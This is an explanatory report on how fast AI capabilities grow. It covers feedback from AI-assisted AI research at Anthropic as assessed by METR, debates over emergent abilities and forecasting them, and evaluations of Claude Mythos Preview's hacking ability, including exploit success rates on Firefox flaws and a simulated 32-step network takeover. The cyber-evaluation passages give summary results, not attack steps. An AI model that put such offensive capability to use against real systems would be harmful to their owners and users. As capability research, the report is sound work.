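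The time needed to develop each new model also limits how fast gains build up. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between models, a small lead takes at least 23 months to double, however much research the company does in the meantime. Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from learning about the other's improvements. The total for each is 1.1, so their gains build on one another.

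### Is the feedback strong enough?

The ratio of *c* to *b* is easier to measure than either number. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that efficiency and effort each grow about threefold a year. That makes the ratio about 1, which is the threshold in the simple model.

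They don't assume that research effort rises in proportion to S, however, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. Instead they ask how much an improvement in software raises ability, and how much that ability adds to research effort. They find that multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the ECI. Progress would then sustain itself if

1 × 6.5 × ε > 1,

where ε is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra ECI point. Research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, so that upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

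Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% per ECI point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when AI brought little clear benefit, and 9% compounded 16 times is a factor of four. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold rise in productivity. The true figure may be lower than 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but the benefit of each extra point also seems to be increasing.

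The estimate depends on many uncertain numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they have almost no direct evidence for ε. They also cite work, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), suggesting that software progress does not sustain itself without further feedback. That work supports a value of *b* above zero but leaves open whether AI researchers could make up for it. Two members of the group wrote for METR in 2026 that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

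Feedback can speed up progress a great deal without making it self-sustaining. If productivity quadruples over 16 points, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so each gain leads to a smaller one, as in a uranium pile below *k* = 1. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, software in the simplest version of the model eventually improves 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without the feedback.

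### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a policy threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. By the calculation above, a feedback strength of 0.5 would be enough to keep progress at twice the pace, so Anthropic could reach its threshold while progress still depended on a growing supply of people and chips.

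In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it didn't believe its models had reached that point, then invited METR to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the investigation, in which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Extra computing power for training didn't explain the speed-up, and METR thought that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it but couldn't have kept it going.

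If feedback explained all of the speed-up and had settled at a constant strength, METR's range would correspond to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67, all below the threshold. But a process that had already crossed the threshold would pass through the same speeds as it accelerated, so one measurement can't show whether the threshold has been crossed.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not part of the investigation, as saying that Anthropic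 seems to have crossed its threshold already.

According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR said that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the key stages of training entirely by itself. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that in August AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If AI had done that share instantly and helped with nothing else, research would have been 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would mean that AI also helped a lot with work that people still led.

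Anthropic's figures also show signs of bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's report that its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Progress in ability increased much less, as Demirer and colleagues would have expected.

In September, before METR published its findings, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the predicted acceleration was hard to find. METR's findings weaken that argument as it applies to Anthropic, but not his point that agents' time horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI have grown more slowly than projected. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's report among his reasons for now expecting superintelligence by 2030. He previously thought it was most of a decade away.

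### Limits from computing power

Even unlimited AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. If good ideas can't replace experiments, a shortage of chips would hold back research just as a shortage of reviewers held back the software company. Two economists in the group, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how well researchers and chips can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

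Better software may also need bigger computers before it helps. Hans Gundlach and others found that software improvements raise efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which ability equals T × min(S, T), where S is the quality of the software, T is the computing power used for training, and min means the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, better software raises ability until S reaches 100, after which ability stays at 10,000.

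Feedback could also produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose a training system has two parts and AI can improve only one of them. Once that part takes almost no time, improving it further saves little. Efficiency also has a limit, so a program that already uses its chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI will probably first improve the parts that are easiest to check, so an acceleration there could fade before it reaches those that are harder to check.

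But the supply of chips isn't fixed. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. More capable AI brings in more money, which companies can spend on more chips, creating a second feedback loop. This loop is slower than the software loop because a company can copy a program in minutes but needs much longer to build a data centre. It would weaken if the extra revenue stopped growing or local opposition blocked construction.

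AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming equally good at everything else. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on tasks that are easy to score, which are also the ones developers can most easily train AI on. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a speed-up limited to such tasks might bring rapid progress in mathematics and software but little in messier work. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a related objection by Epoch AI researchers Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho. They argue that predictions of nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft soon after AI automates its own research often rely on rising ability alone, without serious analysis of how hard these things would be to build.

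## Do AI models gain abilities suddenly, and can the gains be predicted?

Language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers train them with more computing power. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Average loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate a large model's loss before building it. It is much harder to estimate whether the model will be able to add large numbers or write a working program.

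### Abilities that small models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. The table shows some of them.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
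| Doing better on maths problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

Wei and his co-authors concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On the test in the last row, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and three times as many parameters, which suggests that the design was not the obstacle.

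The sizes in the table are rough. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so steady improvement within that range would look like a single jump at 175 billion. Training methods also matter. In one set of experiments, training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but other researchers soon used it to improve smaller models of a different design.

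### The scoring objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from how researchers had scored the answers. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer, a graduate student, had the idea after noticing that a model's performance seemed to change with the metric.

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵, by the compounding rule for long plans. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with ten times as many parameters has half the loss per token.

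| Parameters | Loss per token | Each token right | Wrong tokens out of five | All five right | All 20 right in a longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% | practically 0 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 14% |

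The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, later for longer answers. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden. The smallest model would get about three in 10,000 questions right, so on a 100-question test it would almost certainly score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing marking, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under all-or-nothing marking.

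They also examined claims of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is weaker evidence if most of the tests used those rules anyway, but they also rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tests with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for putting more probability on the right option, and the jumps disappeared. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

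Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, warning that exact matching could make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was already falling while their scores stayed flat. But they thought exact matching didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because models also improved abruptly on classification tests, which don't require long answers where errors can compound.

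### When only complete success counts

The objection shows that a score can jump without any abrupt change inside the model, but the jump can still be important. One wrong digit can send a payment to the wrong account, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. When only complete success is useful, the jump in the strict score is the one that matters. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make this point about policy, where the outcome of interest is often all-or-nothing.

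The objection is more useful for prediction. Someone who knew the loss per token of the first three models in the table could have worked out that the fourth would answer 37% of five-token questions correctly. Predictions from the strict scores alone would have been much less accurate, especially for the longer answers.

This works only if the smooth measure can be converted into the strict one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) looked at a test in which models unscramble words. The models' score for wrong tokens improved steadily at first, then levelled off, and was only weakly related to the number of exact matches. Converting a second smooth score into exact matches would have been too noisy to be useful. Counting errors can mislead because it ignores their size. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,486 is 9,723. The answers 9,724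 and 1,723 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000.

Some tasks do have a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterexample to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The counterexample is valid, but the task is artificial. A model that writes out intermediate results can also reuse its layers for each new token, so having too few layers may matter less in practice.

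### Sudden changes during training

Researchers can also look for jumps within the training of a single model. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that uses information from earlier text to help predict the next token. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

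This usually takes two heads in different layers. The first head labels each word with the word before it, so "Lovelace" carries the label "after Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the second head searches for that label and copies the word that carries it. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this the prototypical circuit. A circuit is a group of components that together do an identifiable job.

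In 2022 Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic reported that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, and that models become much better at using information from earlier in a text at the same point. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, so models with only one layer don't go through this change. Each head helps little with this task without the other, which may be why the ability appears so quickly once both have formed.

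Another example is grokking. Researchers trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon memorised the sums they had practised but got new ones right only by chance. After many more passes through the same sums, they suddenly began to get the new ones right. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that later studies found an earlier sign of this change inside the networks, where the circuits for the general method had been forming gradually while the score stayed flat.

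Hong and Hong looked for a transition in a tiny language model of 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They tracked how long its words were and how many were real. Early in training, the model's output changed from random fragments to coherent words, and they identified a distinct transition point that the loss curve didn't show. They consider their measures continuous, so they think the scoring objection doesn't apply. But a word is real only if all its letters are right, so the count of real words would rise steeply even if the model's choice of letters improved smoothly. The study is weaker evidence of a real transition than induction heads are.

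By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. They still don't know which jumps in behaviour come from a change in how a model works.

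These transitions are compatible with the smooth overall curve. A model learns a huge number of skills at different times, and if each lowers the average loss only slightly, the loss can fall steadily even though the model gains each skill suddenly. This fits Christiano's view that abrupt changes are common within the training of one model but not across the field.

### Training loss and luck

Model size is a poor guide to when an ability will appear, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but used about as much computing power, and it also did well on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. A model's loss may be a better guide.

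*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, during training. Their accuracy began to improve only when their loss fell below a certain level. The same was true when the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score or the probability of the correct option. Snell and colleagues also found that jumps on MMLU and a test of common sense remained under a probability-based score. Gentler scoring had removed LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench, so it evidently removes only some jumps.

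A loss threshold found in one company's models is hard to apply to another's, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of text. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection seemed better when loss was measured on web pages, and the other seemed better when loss was measured on code. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data.

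Luck also affects how well a model performs. A random seed typically sets a network's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their seeds. When tested on adding longer numbers than they were trained on, the networks' results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. To check whether strict scoring had caused this, the researchers also looked at each network's loss on the worst token in its answer, which is a continuous measure, and the clusters remained.

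This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that a network's chance of landing in the successful cluster is 10% at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest. If a developer trains one network of each size, there is an 81% chance that the results will show a single jump from failure to success, equally likely to come at the second size or the third. Averaging over many seeds at each size would show the gradual change, but the largest models are too expensive for companies to train dozens of copies.

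### Forecasts from smaller models

The hardest case for a forecaster is an ability that no existing model has, since a row of scores at chance level contains no trend. Snell and colleagues dealt with this by finetuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. They described a model's score by

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0),

where L is the model's loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, B is the score before that point and A is how steeply the score rises afterwards. Finetuning made abilities appear in weaker models, and the more examples a model practised on, the earlier they appeared. By measuring how E changed with the number of examples, the researchers could estimate where it would be for a model that had seen only the few examples in its prompt.

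Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test scores directly from the computing power C used for training. Their formula for accuracy Q is

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where A and α differ from test to test. This is the same kind of curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for answers in which every token must be right, with computing power in place of parameters. If ten times the computing power halves −ln Q, a model that starts at 1% accuracy goes to 10%, then 32%, then 56%.

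Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used a continuous substitute for test scores. They showed a model a solution written by an expert, usually a stronger AI, and measured how well the model predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step given the earlier ones. They built 80 such measures and chose the one that best predicted later parts of the training data available to them.

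| Forecast by | What they predicted | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | The loss at which an ability appears, on four tests | Up to 4 times the computing power, in the best cases | Within 0.1 nats |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 tests | Up to 6.7 times the computing power | 2.0 percentage points on average, 5.6 at worst |
| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy on ten tests | About 18 times further into the training of one model | 2.4 percentage points on average, 6.9 at worst |

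Loss falls slowly as computing power increases, so an error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in computing power. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, roughly as an early study found, reducing it from 2.0 to 1.9 nats takes almost three times as much computing power. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, however. The method also requires training examples of the task, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

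Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method therefore predicts how an ability will grow after it appears, but not when it will appear. The largest error was on a set of multi-step school maths problems.

Patel and colleagues' forecasts had, on average, roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss (5.9 points) or computing power (5.5 points) over the same stretch of training. But accuracy varied widely between tests. On one science test, their forecast was 6.9 points off, while the forecast from computing power was almost exactly right. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model on fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

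Popular tests may also be unusually predictable. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple trend on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The researchers measured how well a curve fitted the scores, not how far off its predictions were, so the result doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts fail. Some of the irregularity came from how the tests were set up. One common-sense test gave an erratic curve in one study but a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes.

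Careless experiments can also hide a trend. In a 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. They found no reliable trend in loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. The trend became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Even then, they could extrapolate only about one order of magnitude before small errors in the curve made the forecasts unreliable.

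Developers can predict loss over about a tenfold increase in scale, and often further with larger test runs. Once models score clearly above chance on a familiar test, developers can often predict the average score to within a few points as scale increases by about seven to eighteen times. OpenAI reported that it predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models that used up to a thousand times less computing power, though models didn't improve steadily on every problem. An average is easier to predict than any one ability, but the risk from a model may depend on a single dangerous ability rather than the average.

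### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of these methods apply to models that learn by predicting text. Companies now also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to these agents' abilities because they are no longer learning mainly to predict such text. When Patel and colleagues compared 18 models that reason before answering, a ranking by loss correlated only weakly with the models' results on hard tests (0.36), while a combination of the new measures had a correlation of 0.81.

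The same group also tracked their measures in one 7-billion-parameter model during the later stage of training that taught it to reason. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier part of this stage continued to match the measures until the model had received nearly twice as much training. The measures also tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy. But the group forecast only the measures, not the accuracy, and didn't try the method on agents.

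Reinforcement learning could also create thresholds. If a model is rewarded only for complete success, it learns nothing from a task it never completes. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of earning a reward in 1,000 tries, while one that succeeds once in 100 is practically certain to earn one. A small difference in initial ability could therefore determine whether training works. Developers can reduce this effect by rewarding partial success or starting with easier tasks.

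The finetuning results support this, since they show that practice on a task can bring out an ability in a model that otherwise appears to lack it. A forecast based only on the computing power used to train the original model could miss such a gain. METR's time horizons include agents trained this way and have grown at a fairly regular rate, but that trend covers finished models from several companies, which change their data and methods from one model to the next. A developer can't use it to predict which new tasks a particular agent will master after another month of training.

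## Did a modest general gain produce the 2026 jump in AI hacking?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic gave about 50 companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out only two months earlier and could almost never turn a software flaw into a working attack.

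Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If those improvements were modest, Mythos Preview would be a good example of a capability threshold. But Anthropic does train its models to write and repair code. The hacking skill is therefore less surprising than it may sound, because repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

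### How large was the general gain?

Anthropic tracks general ability with its own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company published a chart of the scores without the exact numbers. In comments on *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated them from the chart as 152.6 for Opus 4.6 and 161.0 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 8.4 points in two months.

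Anthropic's earlier models had gained 13.6 points a year, according to a later company document that a reader quotes in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the Mythos*. At that rate, a gain of 8.4 points would take about seven months. In the same document, Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the old trend line, so it came about five months early. Greenblatt included some progress that benchmarks miss and estimated the whole advance at about eight months of progress.

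These figures are rough, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic calculated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the new trend line began. The highest figure comes from starting the line at Opus 4.6, so it depends almost entirely on one new model. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend.

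Naam argued that Mythos Preview had not broken the trend. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and compared Mythos Preview with models from every leading company. In that comparison, Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, while the best score overall had risen at its usual pace. Marcus cited this result in arguing against the alarm over Mythos Preview.

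Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. Zvi accepted it but thought Claude models should be compared with earlier Claude models, because the ECI had consistently underrated them and presumably still did. He argued that if a Claude model stopped lagging on the ECI despite this bias, something had changed.

The conversion is uncertain by a few points. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives about 161 as the outside estimate on Epoch AI's scale and says he has heard it is slightly too high. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noticed that Epoch AI's scores for three earlier Claude models were about 2.5 points above Anthropic's, and expected 163 or 164 for Mythos Preview. The difference between the two estimates is about half the size of the disputed jump.

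Both sides can be right if Anthropic was catching up. Mythos Preview is larger than Opus and costs about five times as much, so Todd infers that it may be five times the size. Zvi thinks size and the passage of time explain the score, although he counts Anthropic's ability to make such a large model useful as a break in itself. Anthropic credits research its staff did without much help from AI, but says it can't publish the details.

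The dispute is about how quickly the gain arrived, but whether there was a threshold depends on the size of the gain. The two models would still be 8.4 points apart in ability if Anthropic had taken a year. The gain equals seven months of ordinary progress, which is not slight, but it is small compared with a change from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding.

### From 2 working exploits to 181

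An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would forbid. Anthropic's best-known figures concern exploit development. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but produced working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and got partway another 29 times. Anthropic describes the test as 250 attempts, which would make the success rate about 72%.

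The conditions were easier than in a real attack. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, and Anthropic had removed the sandbox, a barrier that confines any damage to one part of the browser. Newport reports in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the security researcher Philo Groves objected that the attack needed protections switched off and built on what Opus had found. These conditions limit what we can conclude about the risk to Firefox users, but they don't affect the comparison between the models much, because Opus 4.6 had also worked without those protections. Carlini and colleagues say that, in a separate case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that also got through a browser's sandbox.

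The number 181 also counts successful attempts, nearly all of which used the same two flaws. Anthropic ran the test again without those two, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. The number of different flaws a model can exploit is a fairer measure of the range of its skill than the number of successful attempts.

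Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet could recognise how promising they were but couldn't exploit them, and so wasted its attempts. If so, better judgement made Sonnet less successful because it lacked the skill to use it. Mythos Preview had both the judgement to pick out these flaws and the skill to exploit them.

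Newport preferred another test, CyberGym, in which models reproduce known flaws from a description. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%, which he called solid incremental progress. The results of the two tests look less contradictory when expressed as odds. On CyberGym, the odds of success rose from about 2:1 to 5:1, a factor of 2.4. If "several hundred" attempts means 300, the odds on the Firefox test rose from about 1:150 to 2.6:1, a factor of almost 400. The same gain in ability would produce both results if the logistic curve behind the ECI were about seven times as steep for the Firefox test as for CyberGym. CyberGym may also understate the gain, because faulty questions limit the highest possible score and the models were already close to that limit.

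Anthropic's tests on about a thousand open-source programs show the difference more directly because they use a graded score. A model gets one run from each of about 7,000 starting points, and each run is graded from 1 to 5 by the worst failure the model causes, with 5 meaning complete control of the program's behaviour.

| Severity of failure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
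| Grades 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Grade 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mild failures a little more than doubled, while the most serious kind, grade 5, went from none to ten. The jump in grade 5 failures may be less abrupt than it looks. A model with a 1 in 2,300 chance of reaching grade 5 on each run would still have about a 5% chance of never reaching it in 7,000 runs, so the true rate could have risen only about threefold. Schaeffer and colleagues' scoring objection therefore applies here too, but the strict grade matters in practice because someone who controls a program can do far more with it than someone who can only crash it.

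Newport also cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. That jump was at least as steep as the one on the Firefox test, but it did not transform computer security. So a sudden rise on one hacking test is weak evidence of a sudden rise in practical hacking power.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Results from outside Anthropic are stronger evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. In AISI's tests a month later, a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten.

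If the 32 steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt, the compounding rule implies that a model that finishes three attempts in ten gets each step right with probability 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%. To finish six in ten, it would need a probability of 0.6^(1/32), or 98.4%. The per-step probability can also be estimated from the average number of steps completed.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks out of 10 | Reliability implied by the average | Reliability implied by full attacks |
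|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 95.3% | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 | – | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 3 | – | 96.3% |

Raising reliability by about two percentage points per step is enough to go from three successes in ten to six, although this requires cutting the error rate from 3.7% to 1.6%. The rule fits the results only loosely. At 95.3% reliability per step, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two attacks in ten, and at 97.6%, the first version of Mythos Preview should have finished between four and five. Both finished fewer, which would happen if a few late steps were much harder than the rest. Ten attempts are too few to settle this, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

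Mistakes did not end an attempt in the simulation either. The network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model could keep trying until it ran out of tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so success depended on the token limit as well as on the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

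AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, at 80% success and with a much smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than both trends predicted.

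The test had too few hard tasks to measure the size of the excess. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the limit on tokens, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a faster trend or a single break from the old one.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

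In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public evidence from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that people who had judged the two models equal were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

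Seven months is not much more than the five months by which Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's trend in general ability. But if Naam is right that the model was on the industry's trend in general ability, its hacking ability was well ahead of its general ability. Claude's strength in coding could explain that gap without a threshold.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more high-severity and critical flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and nobody knows how many flaws Opus 4.6 would have found with the same funding.

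Money can replace ability more easily in a search than in a long attack. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Suppose a weaker model would find such a flaw once in 5,000 runs and a stronger one once in 1,000. If each run of the weaker model costs a fifth as much, both models find the flaw for the same amount of money on average.

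The same calculation gives a different answer for the Firefox exploits. Opus 4.6 needed roughly 150 attempts per success and Mythos Preview needed 1.4. Even at five times the price, Mythos Preview was about twenty times cheaper per working exploit, if attempts were about equally long. A bigger budget can't plausibly explain that result. Better tools, which Marcus credits with much of AI's recent progress, can't plausibly explain it either, because Anthropic gave the models in its formal test the same set-up.

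Independent tests of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws had mixed results. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in a trial by XBOW, a security company, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But once XBOW took cost into account, giving GPT-5.5 more time was often as good or better. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

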